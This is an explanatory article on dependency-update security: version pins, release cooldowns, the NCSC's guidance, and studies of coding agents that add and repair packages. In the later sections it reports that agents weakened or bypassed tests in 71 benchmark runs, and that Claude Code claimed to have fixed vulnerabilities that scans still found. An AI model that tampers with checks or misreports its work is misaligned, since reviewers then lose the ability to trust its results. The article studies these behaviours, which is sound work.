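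The pin is useful even then, because the malicious code has to arrive through an update, which normally leaves a pull request that investigators can find later. A workflow that uses a label runs the malicious code on its next run, with no change to the project's repository. The pin also delays the update until the bot next checks for one. A bot that checked once a week would probably have missed the malicious trivy-action, because the maintainers removed it within a day or so.

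GitGuardian recommends configuring Renovate not to change a pin unless the version label changes too. This makes most sense for complete version numbers such as 0.33.1, which should always refer to the same code. If the commit behind one changes, someone should find out why before any workflow runs the new commit. A new commit under a broad label such as "v4" is usually harmless, because maintainers routinely move the label when they publish a new version, such as 4.2 after 4.1.

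A pin also applies only to the action it names. That action may call others by movable labels, which is how the changed-files attack spread. The tj-actions workflow used another tj-actions action, which used the reviewdog action that the attacker had altered.

A project that refused all updates would avoid these attacks but miss security fixes for its actions. A team that wants those fixes needs a way to judge a new commit before its workflows run it.

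### Checking the author, the kind of change and the content

A merge rule can check who made a change, what kind of change it is, or what the new code contains. GitHub's sample workflow checks the author and the kind of change, as did the JHipster rule that let through the malicious axios release. Neither check shows that the new code is safe.

Teams can strengthen the author check by requiring a valid signature from the bot on every commit. Renovate signs its commits, so this rule would have rejected the false Renovate commit in the changed-files attack, which GitHub marked as unverified. Renovate's author doubts that most people look at this mark or require signatures. But even a perfect author check would have accepted the proposals at Capsule and k8gb, because those did come from Renovate.

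A rule that checked which files had changed would have caught the 2023 commits. A normal Dependabot update edits version files and lockfiles; it doesn't add a workflow or alter every JavaScript file in a project. The same rule would not have flagged the change at Capsule, where Renovate replaced one commit identifier with another, as it does whenever it updates a pin.

Content is harder to check automatically, because malicious code can pass ordinary tests, as it could with axios. StepSecurity's tool detected both attacks from unexpected network connections, but only once the malicious code was running. StepSecurity, which sells the tool, says it can also block such connections.

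Before anything runs, a merge rule could also refuse commits that are outside every branch of an action's repository. Sharma found that the malicious Trivy commits belonged to no branch, and GitHub displayed a warning about this on the commits' pages. This check would only establish where the code came from, though, and the malicious keyv release in August 2026 came from the project's real repository.

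A person who approves an update because it comes from Renovate and changes only a pin is relying on the same information as an auto-merge rule. A reviewer could have quickly compared the commits for setup-trivy, a companion action compromised in the same attack. The malicious commit added 117 lines, while the genuine commit whose message the attacker had copied added four.

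## Waiting before a new release is merged

Waiting before merging a new release lowers a team's risk, even if the team doesn't examine the code itself, because it gives other people time to do so. A cooldown is a set period that must pass after a release before a bot proposes it or a tool installs it. The malicious versions of axios, chalk and debug stayed online for two or three hours, so a bot that waited a day would have avoided them.

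### How the wait works

The waiting period is counted separately for each release. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that the period starts at a time the registry records, because a publisher who could choose the date could make a new release look old. If the registry gives no time, current versions of Renovate hold the update back, while versions before 42 proposed it immediately.

Suppose a team sets a delay of three days, and a package's maintainers publish version 1.1.0 on Monday and 1.1.1 on Wednesday. Renovate opens a pull request for 1.1.0 on Thursday and holds back 1.1.1. If nobody has merged the pull request by Saturday, Renovate changes it to 1.1.1. Renovate doesn't wait for a period without releases, so a package that changes often still gets updates.

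By default, neither bot opens a pull request until the delay ends, and Renovate doesn't create a branch either. This protects the build machines as well as the main branch, because no checks run on the new package. A team can instead have Renovate create the branch immediately and mark it "pending" until the release is old enough. That setting still delays the automatic merge, but it may let the checks run malicious code on the first day.

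Both bots propose security updates without waiting, because attackers may already be exploiting the vulnerability. When Dependabot prepares a security update, it overrides the delays that a project has set in pnpm and Yarn, two JavaScript package managers. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of cooldown settings, explains that these delays could otherwise block the fix.

According to Renovate's *Security Presets*, the bot also doesn't check a release's age when it pins a dependency or replaces one package with another. It can't check the age of packages in a lockfile refresh, because the package manager chooses the versions. With npm, Renovate reduces this gap by passing on a cutoff date, and npm ignores any newer releases, including those of indirect dependencies. But if the old lockfile already contains a release newer than the cutoff, npm stops with an error. Renovate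 then tries again without the cutoff and logs a warning.

The waiting period is measured least reliably for the actions that build workflows call. When a version label moves to a new commit, Renovate may count from that version's original release date and let the new commit through at once. A delay might therefore not have stopped the malicious trivy-action commit at Capsule, which arrived under the existing label 0.33.1. Dependabot has a similar weakness because it counts from the date of the commit behind a label, so a 100-day-old commit released yesterday passes a seven-day delay.

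### From withdrawn releases to malicious ones

Renovate first delayed updates because npm lets publishers withdraw a version within 72 hours of its release, which can break builds for projects that have already moved to it. Arkins added a check called "unpublish-safe", which marked an update as pending until the release was 24 hours old. In 2019, according to Tanaka and colleagues, Renovate introduced `stabilityDays`, which let teams choose how many days to wait. Renovate's maintainers later renamed the setting `minimumReleaseAge`. Depfu, another update service, began holding back releases in June 2019, mainly to send its users fewer pull requests.

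GitHub added a cooldown option to Dependabot in July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues write that GitHub presented it as a security feature, but GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) doesn't mention malicious releases. GitHub recommended it for stable projects that update cautiously, for packages with frequent releases and for teams that wanted fewer patch updates.

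Package managers then added a delay of their own, which can also cover installs that no bot started. pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, the month of the chalk and debug attack, followed by Bun in October and npm in February 2026. The main Python installers now have one too, and Bundler, for Ruby, added one in June 2026. According to the security company Socket, when a release is too new, pnpm installs the most recent version that is old enough.

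These tools use at least 14 different names for the setting, and their units differ. A one-week delay is written as 7 in npm (days), 10,080 in pnpm (minutes) and 604,800 in Bun (seconds). A developer who copied the 7 from npm's file to pnpm's would get a delay of seven minutes.

An optional setting helps only those who turn it on, so some tools now wait by default. In November 2025, jvt.me's *Building a more secure npm ecosystem with Mend Renovate* announced a three-day delay for npm packages in Renovate's "best practices" configuration, which many teams copy as a whole. pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11.0, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

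Dependabot's default three-day wait began on 14 July 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that the wait applies to every type of package the bot supports and that a team can change its length or turn it off. Snyk's automatic upgrade pull requests have a longer wait of 21 days, which users can't change.

### When a delay helps

A delay works if the registry removes the malicious release before the delay ends. Let *R* be the number of hours that the release stays on the registry, *D* the delay, and *C* the time between the bot's checks. The bot can propose the release only during the last *R* − *D* hours. If a check is equally likely to fall at any time, the chance that the bot proposes the release is

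(*R* − *D*) / *C*

A negative result means no chance, and a result above 1 means certainty.

The malicious axios version was online for about three hours (*R* ≈ 3), so a bot that checks daily with no delay has a 3/24, or one in eight, chance of proposing it. For the malicious versions of chalk and debug, which were online for two hours, the chance is one in twelve. These odds are low for any one project, but across thousands of projects some bots would probably propose a malicious version. Daily checks are common. Tanaka and colleagues cite He and colleagues' finding that 56.2 per cent of the check frequencies in Dependabot configurations were daily. With a three-day delay (*D* = 72), the chance is zero in both cases.

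If a malicious release goes undetected for four weeks, or 672 hours, a three-day delay leaves 600 hours in which the bot can propose it, so a bot that checks daily is certain to do so. The update arrives on about the fourth day instead of the first, and the project runs the malicious code for about 25 days instead of 28. A seven-day delay cuts this to about 21 days but doesn't keep the code out.

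Even if somebody discovers the problem during the delay, the bot may still propose the release when the delay ends, unless the registry has removed it or a person steps in.

Recent attacks on npm packages have mostly been short. A table from Amazon Web Services lists 30 minutes for an attack on TanStack in May 2026, 93 minutes for one on Bitwarden's command-line tool in April, and less than 24 hours for one on node-ipc in May. Datadog, a monitoring company, calculates in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that a 12-hour wait would have been long enough to avoid both the axios attack and s1ngularity, an August 2025 attack whose packages were online for around four hours. Datadog calls 12 hours an aggressive lower bound and notes that people usually recommend a week.

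Datadog also found that half of the organisations it examined used at least one dependency within a day of its release. These attacks did their damage in that same period, but the figure doesn't show how many of the installs came from bots.

### The review of 21 incidents

To explain why it chose three days, GitHub cites an unnamed review of 21 widely reported attacks and other incidents between 2018 and 2026. The number, the years and GitHub's four examples match *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a programmer's blog post on daniakash.pages.dev. Its author estimated how long each malicious version was available, and counted an attack as blocked by a seven-day delay if the registry removed or flagged the version within that time.

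| Judgement | Number | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Would have blocked the attack | 11 | axios, trivy-action, Nx (s1ngularity), Gluestack, tj-actions/changed-files, reviewdog, Ultralytics, Solana web3.js, Ledger Connect Kit, torchtriton, ua-parser-js |
| Would have narrowed the exposure | 2 | colors and faker, dependency confusion |
| Would not have helped | 8 | Polyfill.io, XZ Utils, 3CX, node-ipc (2022), Log4Shell, Codecov, SolarWinds, event-stream |

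The author says the review isn't a controlled study and that its 21 incidents are the ones developers are most likely to have heard of. The review can't include undiscovered attacks, which are the most likely to outlast a delay, so it may make waiting look more effective than it is.

Some of the 11 successes are also doubtful. The attackers who compromised trivy-action and changed-files moved existing version labels, so a delay might not have stopped them. For this reason, the article *Dependency cooldowns* treats the Trivy attack differently from the axios attack, which it says a delay would probably have stopped.

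Other choices make the delay look less effective. The author included SolarWinds, 3CX, Polyfill.io and Codecov, which weren't attacks through a package registry, and Log4Shell, which was an accidental flaw in a genuine library. Without those five and the three attacks on actions, 13 incidents remain, and by the author's judgements a seven-day delay would have blocked eight of them.

GitHub chose three days, not seven. The malicious torchtriton package was online for about five days, so Dependabot's default delay would not have blocked it. The review gives the Gluestack attack's length only as "days". A three-day delay would clearly have blocked six of the 13 attacks: axios, Nx, Ultralytics, Solana web3.js, Ledger Connect Kit and ua-parser-js. Most of the review's short attacks still fall within three days, as GitHub says, but the review doesn't show that three days protects as well as seven.

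The author writes in the table that a delay would have reduced exposure to the sabotaged release of the colors package, but writes in the text that no delay would have caught the sabotage. The table is probably closer to the truth. People had noticed the maintainer's endless loop by the next day, so a team with a delay would have had time to block the update.

Woodruff's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), which helped to popularise the idea, had a similar result from a smaller count. The survey of package managers reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week. The two counts may include many of the same well-known attacks, so they aren't independent confirmation.

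### Who had set a delay before it became the default

Tanaka and colleagues studied the period from July 2025, when Dependabot introduced its cooldown option, to the end of April 2026. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (about 9 per cent) had set a cooldown at some point.

The researchers excluded one repository whose owners had written `default: 4` where Dependabot expected `default-days: 4`. The file appeared to set a delay but did not delay any updates.

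A repository can set a separate delay for each type of package, and the 135 repositories had 251 such settings at the end of the study. Of these, 244 included a general delay, which was seven days in 157 cases (64.3 per cent) and ranged from two to 42 days in the rest. Fewer than one in ten of the 251 settings had a separate delay for major, minor or patch releases.

Two of the researchers independently read the commits, pull requests and issues around each project's first cooldown to find out why the team had added it. They could identify a motive in 92 of the 135 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 of those 83, the team added the cooldown in response to a linter warning, usually from zizmor.

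Zizmor may also explain why seven days was so popular, because it warns about any Dependabot cooldown shorter than that unless the user changes its threshold. In all six cases where a team lengthened its general delay, the delay went from three or four days to seven. Tanaka and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they warn that the popularity of seven days isn't evidence that it is the best choice.

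Teams that merge updates automatically have the most to gain from waiting, but they weren't clearly more likely to have set a cooldown. GitHub's auto-merge was on for at least one Dependabot pull request in 20.0 per cent of the repositories with a cooldown and 13.4 per cent of those without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as the number of contributors and bot pull requests. Their measure of auto-merging missed merges by third-party apps and some workflows.

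No repository in the sample permanently removed its cooldown while still using Dependabot. In the few cases where teams removed it, they were trying to fix technical problems, and they mostly restored it afterwards. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026. The axios attack on 31 March may have prompted some of the increase, though the researchers couldn't isolate its effect.

These results describe popular public projects in the feature's first ten months, before GitHub made waiting the default. The study measured adoption but didn't compare attacks on projects with and without a delay, so it can't be used to estimate how much protection the delay gave.

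### If everyone waits

A delay helps only if someone finds the problem in the meantime. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns turn everyone who hasn't set one into "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", who install the malicious release and suffer the theft that warns the people who waited. It argues that this is unfair to the victims and probably can't work as a rule for everyone. If all users waited a week, an attack that only victims could reveal would be discovered a week later.

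InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* reports an exchange on Hacker News about the same problem. The user woodruffw, apparently Woodruff, replied that cooldowns depend "on security scanning parties, not on innocent users being victimized". Security companies and researchers download new releases to inspect them and have no reason to wait. He thought three days was fairly short but should give them enough time.

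Scanning is widespread, and GitHub's database gained more than 6,500 notices of malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. But the total doesn't show how quickly anyone found each package, or how often a victim's report led to the discovery. StepSecurity detected the attacks on changed-files and trivy-action only once the code was running in real workflows, so it could not have given that early warning if every workflow had waited.

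Scanners can also miss malicious packages. Datadog, which makes a scanner called GuardDog, acknowledges that such tools detect a malicious package only if they have rules for the signs the attacker leaves. The scanning reply is therefore strong when an attacker reuses known methods, such as an installation script that downloads a trojan, and weaker when the method is new.

The free-rider article proposes moving the delay to the registry, in an "upload queue". A publisher would upload a release as usual, but nobody could install it in the normal way until the queue period ended. Scanners and volunteers could examine it during that time, and the registry could notify all the package's maintainers that a release was coming. Such a notice might have alerted axios's other maintainers to a version they hadn't planned.

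Debian, a version of Linux, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition. Gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an alternative address that delays new releases by 48 hours.

An upload queue would cover every user without any configuration, and nobody would be an accidental tester. But it would depend even more on scanners, because ordinary users couldn't install the release and discover that it was harmful. The registry would also need staff to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue. The article suggests charging companies for faster review to help pay for this.

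### Fixes that arrive late

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a delay applies equally to an urgent fix by a trusted maintainer and an attacker's release. The point is correct, though Sonatype sells a competing approach. The exemption for security updates solves part of the problem. It doesn't cover a fix for a product-crashing bug that isn't a vulnerability, or a security fix that the maintainers publish before they announce the flaw.

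When each version has its own waiting period, a project can merge a bad release after its fix has been published. In the earlier example, suppose that version 1.1.0 had a serious bug and the maintainers published 1.1.1 on Wednesday to fix it. On Thursday the bot would still propose 1.1.0, and an auto-merge rule would accept it if the tests passed. The bot would not propose the fix until Saturday. The developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping a version if a newer one follows soon afterwards.

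A three-day wait is much shorter than the mean lag of about 25 days that He and colleagues measured after projects adopted Dependabot, but it is close to the median of 3.62 days. The delay will therefore affect well-maintained projects most. Projects can exempt packages from the wait, but Tanaka and colleagues found exclusion lists in only five repositories. Reasons for the exclusions included letting through packages from the same organisation and getting fixes for cryptographic libraries quickly.

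Renovate users who need a fix immediately can also release a held update by hand from the dashboard. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, ends the delay automatically when the version in use has a known vulnerability or its publisher has withdrawn it.

### Patient attackers

The best-known attack that a delay wouldn't have stopped was on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux. In 2024, investigators found a backdoor, hidden code that could give an attacker access. The person who planted it had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust, and the code went out in an ordinary release from someone with permission to publish.

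The review of 21 incidents lists the exposure for XZ Utils as "2+ years". That appears to include the time the attacker spent building trust, although the author defines exposure as starting when the malicious version comes out. Only the shorter period between that release and the discovery of the attack matters for a cooldown. The author still judged that a seven-day delay wouldn't have helped.

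Attackers can also adapt to the delay. Datadog expects some to write code that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed. A scanner might still find the code by reading it, but nobody would see it steal anything during that period. But the attacker must then keep the code hidden for longer and can't use stolen credentials straight away. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system.

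### Installs that the bot doesn't control

A delay in Dependabot or Renovate applies only to the updates those bots propose. A developer who adds a package by hand can still install a version that came out ten minutes ago. The free-rider article gives the example of LiteLLM, a Python library that attackers compromised in March 2026. Running `pip install litellm` on a developer's computer, outside any project's settings, could have installed the malicious version.

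Renovate's maintainers therefore recommend setting the delay in the package manager as well. The bot doesn't read the package manager's setting, so a team has to keep the two settings consistent. Developers were still discussing a built-in delay for Go and for Composer, the PHP package manager, when the survey last covered them. The survey's author found no such discussion for Maven or Gradle, the main Java tools. Projects that use any of these four tools have to rely on the bots for the delay.

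### The NCSC's advice to approve updates by hand

In June 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended more human control over dependency updates in *Software supply chain attacks* (2026). According to ITPro's summary, *NCSC urges organizations to shore up supply chain security practices*, the guidance advises organisations to pause automatic updates where a compromise may be present, and to review and approve new versions manually. It also advises them to balance deploying patches quickly against updating dependencies slowly.

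Once an attack is known, a team can pause its bot until the registry has removed the bad versions. Turning off auto-merge alone wouldn't be enough, because the checks on the bot's pull requests would still install the package. A pause comes too late for a merge in the first hour of an attack, like JHipster's, whereas a cooldown works even if the team has had no warning.

Manual approval takes more work than a delay, and on the first day it adds little protection if the person only looks at the test results, as people probably did with many of the malicious axios updates. An automatic merge on the fourth day benefits from anything scanners have found by then. The delay adds almost no protection against a backdoor that stays hidden for weeks, but a reviewer who reads the new code has some chance of noticing it.

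Delayed auto-merge with an exemption for security fixes partly achieves the balance the NCSC wants, but doesn't meet the advice on manual approval. In another alert from 2026, NHS England told developers to pin versions known to be good and to consider delaying new packages, which is closer to a cooldown. A team can also combine the methods by having the bot wait before it proposes any update and then having a person read the updates to its most sensitive packages. GitHub also advises users to keep reviewing updates before merging them, even with the new default.

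## Coding agents that choose and update dependencies

Coding agents, as well as dependency bots, now change projects' dependencies. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes code, runs commands and opens pull requests with little step-by-step direction. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are well-known examples. People mostly use agents to build features and fix bugs, and the agents add, remove and update packages as part of that work.

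### How an agent's update differs from a bot's

A bot's update follows from its configuration. Anyone who reads the file can work out which packages the bot may change and when. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, which may not mention dependencies at all. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web service export its reports as PDF files. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the code, then either writes the export itself, uses a package the project already has or picks a new one.
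2. If it picks a new package, it also picks a version. This may come from the registry, from a web search or from the model's training data, in which case it may be old.
3. It installs the package on the machine where it is working, often the developer's own computer.
4. It edits the project's code to use the package and runs the tests. If they fail, it may try a different version or a different package.
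5. It opens a pull request, if the developer wants one.

A bot skips the first step, and in the second it only looks for a newer version of a package the project already uses. Merge rules and review apply after the fifth step, when the package may already have run on a computer that holds the developer's keys. A bot's update also runs before the merge, but on a build machine, which a team can keep free of secrets.

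The agent also picks the installation method. GitGuardian warns that the agent might use pip, Python's standard installer, when the team has secured only uv, a newer package manager. It might also download from a public registry when the company normally uses a private copy.

Companies accept this unpredictability because fixed rules can handle only simple changes. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a rule-based system that had produced around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. It worked well for repeatable edits, such as replacing a call to an outdated function. Writing rules for more complex changes took specialised expertise, and Spotify gives its automatic Maven dependency updater as an example.

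### The LiteLLM case

LiteLLM is a Python library for calling language models from different companies. At 10:52 UTC on 24 March 2026, a malicious version, 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the main Python registry. FutureSearch (2026), which discovered the attack, found no matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. The package included a file that Python runs whenever a Python program starts in the same environment, so the malware didn't need an installation script to steal cloud credentials and access keys. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 was also malicious, and links both versions to the campaign that had begun with Trivy five days earlier.

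GitGuardian helped investigate an infection that a coding agent caused. The agent updated the lockfile of a uv project that depended on LiteLLM, and the update downloaded and ran the malicious release. The project was a machine-learning experiment outside the company's existing monitoring, which did not detect the infection. Someone later noticed an unusual load on the system.

A mistake by the attacker probably caused the load. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the malware had a bug that made it start processes endlessly, which could crash a machine. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed on this machine.

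Most controls on dependency bots would have made no difference:

- A merge rule or a required approval would have come too late, because updating the lockfile was enough to run the malware.
- A cooldown in Dependabot or Renovate would not have applied, because neither bot made the update.
- The old lockfile protected the project only until the agent changed it.
- An inventory of the company's packages would have missed an experiment that nobody had registered.

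A three-day delay in uv's own settings would have excluded the malicious versions, since FutureSearch reported at 20:15 UTC that PyPI had already withdrawn them. GitGuardian recommends setting a delay in every package manager on a machine, including unused ones, so that an agent doesn't bypass the delay by accident. An agent that can edit the settings can still override them.

GitGuardian's brief account doesn't identify the agent or include whether anyone had asked for the update. A developer who ran the same command that day would have gotten the same infection. GitGuardian thinks AI increases the scale of existing threats more than it changes their nature.

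AI tools also played a part in the discovery. FutureSearch found the malware after a plug-in for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to help him check the package and decide what to do next. Claude confirmed the malicious code in an isolated container and gave him the address for reporting it.

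There is little data on how often agents install packages. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports an estimate by the company Bloom Security, based on telemetry from dozens of organisations. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical endpoint, such as an employee's laptop, and close to 350 on a developer's machine. These totals exclude the packages' own dependencies. Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer before it is installed.

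Bloom, a vendor, used this figure to argue that agents make a flaw it had found in npm more serious. The article doesn't explain how Bloom counted repeated installs of the same package, or give a figure for installs by people. An agent that installs the same testing tool in a new workspace every day could account for many installs without making a new choice.

### Which versions agents choose

Several studies use AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The studies mostly analyse a subset from popular repositories. The data is from 2025, so the results describe older agents than those in use now.

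*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests written by agents with 6,618 written by people. It examined 117,062 changes to the files that list a project's dependencies. Of the agents' changes, 45 per cent added a package, 29.5 per cent removed one and 25.5 per cent changed a version. For each package added or updated, the study checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened.

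| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those where a safe version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those that needed a major update to become safe | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did, though both did so rarely. When either chose a vulnerable version, a safe one usually existed, so people, too, had usually overlooked a safe version. Of the vulnerabilities that people introduced, 23.3 per cent were critical, compared with 12.0 per cent of those that agents introduced.

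More than a third of the vulnerable versions the agents chose were at least one major version behind a safe one. This gives some indication of how outdated the agents' choices were, though the study didn't measure that directly. Old versions in the models' training data could explain the lag, but the study didn't test this.

Singla and colleagues also subtract the changes that introduced vulnerabilities from those that fixed them, which gives −98 for agents and +1,316 for people. This comparison is weaker, because the researchers didn't know whether the two groups were doing similar work. Someone assigned to clear security alerts will fix many vulnerabilities, while an agent building a feature may have no reason to fix any. People's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, so the tasks probably differed.

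The study has no comparison with Dependabot or Renovate. It also counts only vulnerabilities that were public at the time, so a malicious release in its first few hours would count as safe.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found much more cautious behaviour in the same dataset. Of 26,760 pull requests in four language groups, only 345 (1.3 per cent) added a new dependency, and these added 2,128 packages in total. Agents specified a version 75.0 per cent of the time when they added a dependency, although the study counted open-ended ranges such as "1.0 or later". The new packages were mostly testing and development tools, whose updates are among those that teams most readily merge without review.

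These results are hard to reconcile. Singla and colleagues' percentages work out to about 24,000 additions by agents, more than ten times Twist and Zhang's total, from a sample only a quarter larger. Singla and colleagues covered more package systems, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference. Both teams used text patterns to read the dependency files, and one team's patterns may have counted far too many additions or far too few. Twist and Zhang found additions in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems very low for languages whose projects use so many packages. How often agents add dependencies is therefore uncertain.

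### Merge rates for agents, people and bots

In Twist and Zhang's sample, developers merged 72.5 per cent of all the agents' pull requests, but only 57.4 per cent of those that added a dependency. The study had no human comparison group. The lower rate could mean that reviewers are wary of new packages, or that pull requests adding them tend to be larger and more ambitious.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) note in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that earlier work reported lower merge rates for agents than for people. In their analysis of 40,214 AIDev pull requests, the submitter's characteristics had the strongest association with the outcome for both groups.

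The best comparison of people, agents and bots covers changes to infrastructure code rather than dependency updates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed the files describing an organisation's servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9 per cent of pull requests from people, 76.3 per cent of those openly written by agents, 87.4 per cent of those where the agent's role wasn't disclosed and 51.8 per cent of those from bots.

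The bots' merge rate is low mostly because they often close a dependency update when a newer one replaces it, not because developers rejected half of their work. The high rate for undisclosed agents is also misleading, because they worked in projects that merge a larger share of all pull requests. People's own merge rate was 86.2 per cent in those projects and 75.6 per cent elsewhere. Within the same project, both kinds of agent pull request were merged less often than people's.

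None of these figures isolates dependency updates by agents. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a plan for a closer comparison. The researchers will collect pull requests by people, bots and agents from the same repositories, select those that mention vulnerabilities, and scan the code before and after each change.

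### Repairing what an update breaks

When an update breaks a project, an agent can try to adapt the project's code. Researchers have tested this with increasingly strict definitions of success.

*Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) used 103 Java dependency updates from the BUMP collection, each of which had stopped a project from compiling. A program sent a language model the broken file and the compiler's error message. The fullest prompt also included the faulty line, the relevant changes in the library and instructions to reason step by step. The program then put the model's answer into the project, ran the build and ran the project's existing tests.

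OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of five models, got 28 of the 103 projects (27 per cent) to compile and pass their tests. It fixed 78 per cent of individual compilation errors, but a project with one remaining error still doesn't build. The researchers chose small, cheap models and gave each one attempt per file, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

One of the repairs also shows the limits of this definition of success. A library that produces PDFs had started to require a base location for finding other files. The model supplied the current folder, and the project compiled and passed its tests. But in production, the program will look for its images and fonts relative to the folder someone starts it from, and the tests may not have covered starting it from a different one.

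Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, used hidden tests to measure correct behaviour more closely. They started with 4,660 merged pull requests in which Dependabot, Renovate or a similar bot proposed an update and a person then changed the code or tests. They split each one into the version change, the developer's repair and the new tests. They kept a case only if the new tests failed with the update alone, passed with both the update and the repair, and failed with the repair alone. This left 203 tasks in five package systems.

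Each agent was given the old project and told to make the update. It had an hour and could read documentation and run the existing tests, but it couldn't see the developer's repair or the new tests. The best combination of agent software and model, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3 per cent). The same model completed only 70 tasks in Claude Code, so the surrounding software made a large difference. Sixty-five of the tasks weren't solved by any of the ten combinations.

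The researchers used two language models to classify the 1,262 failed runs, and a run could have more than one label. The update was incomplete in 36.5 per cent of the runs, the program ran but behaved wrongly in 31.5 per cent, and the agent misdiagnosed the problem in 28.6 per cent. In 71 runs, the agent weakened or bypassed tests. These figures are approximate because the two models' labels agreed only moderately. Test tampering is particularly relevant to auto-merge, because an agent that can edit the tests can make a required check pass.

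In one behavioural failure, the database ArcadeDB was moving to a new version of a query engine that reports an error when a whole number becomes too large. The old version let the calculation continue. Two agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, but the hidden test required the error.

The failure was less clear in another task, where a GitLab library had changed its identification numbers to a larger integer type. Two agents adopted the new type in one part of the program but converted the numbers back in another. Their repairs failed the hidden tests, even though the library's migration guide explicitly allowed users to convert the numbers. A reviewer might reasonably have accepted these repairs, so the 49.3 per cent figure may understate the share of usable work.

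Every update in the sample had needed human work, so the result isn't a failure rate for routine updates. The agent did better when the researchers told it to read the migration guide, search for every affected part of the code and check the result. With those instructions, the best combination completed 115 tasks (56.7 per cent).

Luo and colleagues also cite a September 2026 case in which Spotify reported that an automated dependency upgrade passed its safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users. They don't say whether a rule or an agent made the upgrade, or whether anyone approved it.

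### Updates that pass the tests but leave the vulnerability

A security update can fail without breaking anything if it leaves the vulnerable code in place. Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *VulnBump*, using 307 security upgrades in 43 projects. After each attempt, they installed the project on a clean system, scanned it for the targeted vulnerabilities, built it and ran its existing tests. They compared a plain version change with three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives the percentage of the 307 upgrades that met each condition.

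| | Version change only | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with Snyk's scan | Snyk's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted vulnerabilities gone | 62.2 | 63.5 | 83.7 | 97.1 |
| Project installs, builds and passes its tests | 64.2 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Both | 46.9 | 59.6 | 77.5 | 90.2 |

A rule based only on the second row would rate the three agents about equally. But with Claude Code alone, about a third of the 307 attempts left a working project that still had a targeted vulnerability. The agent had often chosen too small an update, or a version that still had the flaw. In 70 of its 124 failures, it reported fixing vulnerabilities that the scan still found.

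The plain version change only switched to the version that Snyk recommended, much like a bot's update. It succeeded in 144 cases. Claude Code alone failed in 20 of those, including 15 where it chose a version that Snyk still flagged. Of the 163 upgrades where the plain change failed, Claude Code alone completed 36.2 per cent and Snyk's agent completed 82.2 per cent. So an agent without a vulnerability scan can do worse than a fixed rule on easy updates, even though it does better overall.

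Snyk's researchers wrote the study, and the company sells the agent that ranked first. They used Snyk's scanner to select the vulnerabilities and to judge the fixes. Vulnerability databases sometimes disagree about which version is safe, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. The scoring also didn't penalise new vulnerabilities, which appeared after 62 of the Snyk agent's attempts, compared with 33 for Claude Code alone.

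Major updates were harder for all the agents. Snyk's agent succeeded on 96 per cent of smaller updates but 81 per cent of major ones, and Claude Code alone succeeded on 70 per cent of smaller updates but 42 per cent of major ones. The study used only the projects' existing tests, so it could miss changes in behaviour.

### Handing alerts to an agent

In April 2026, GitHub announced in *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* that users can assign vulnerability alerts from its Dependabot bot to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The agent examines how the project uses the package, opens a draft pull request with a fix, and tries to fix any test failures the update causes. Users can assign several agents to one alert and compare their drafts.

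GitHub presents the agents as an addition to Dependabot for cases that need more than a new version number. For example, if a release is malicious and no fixed version exists, an agent can return the project to the last safe version.

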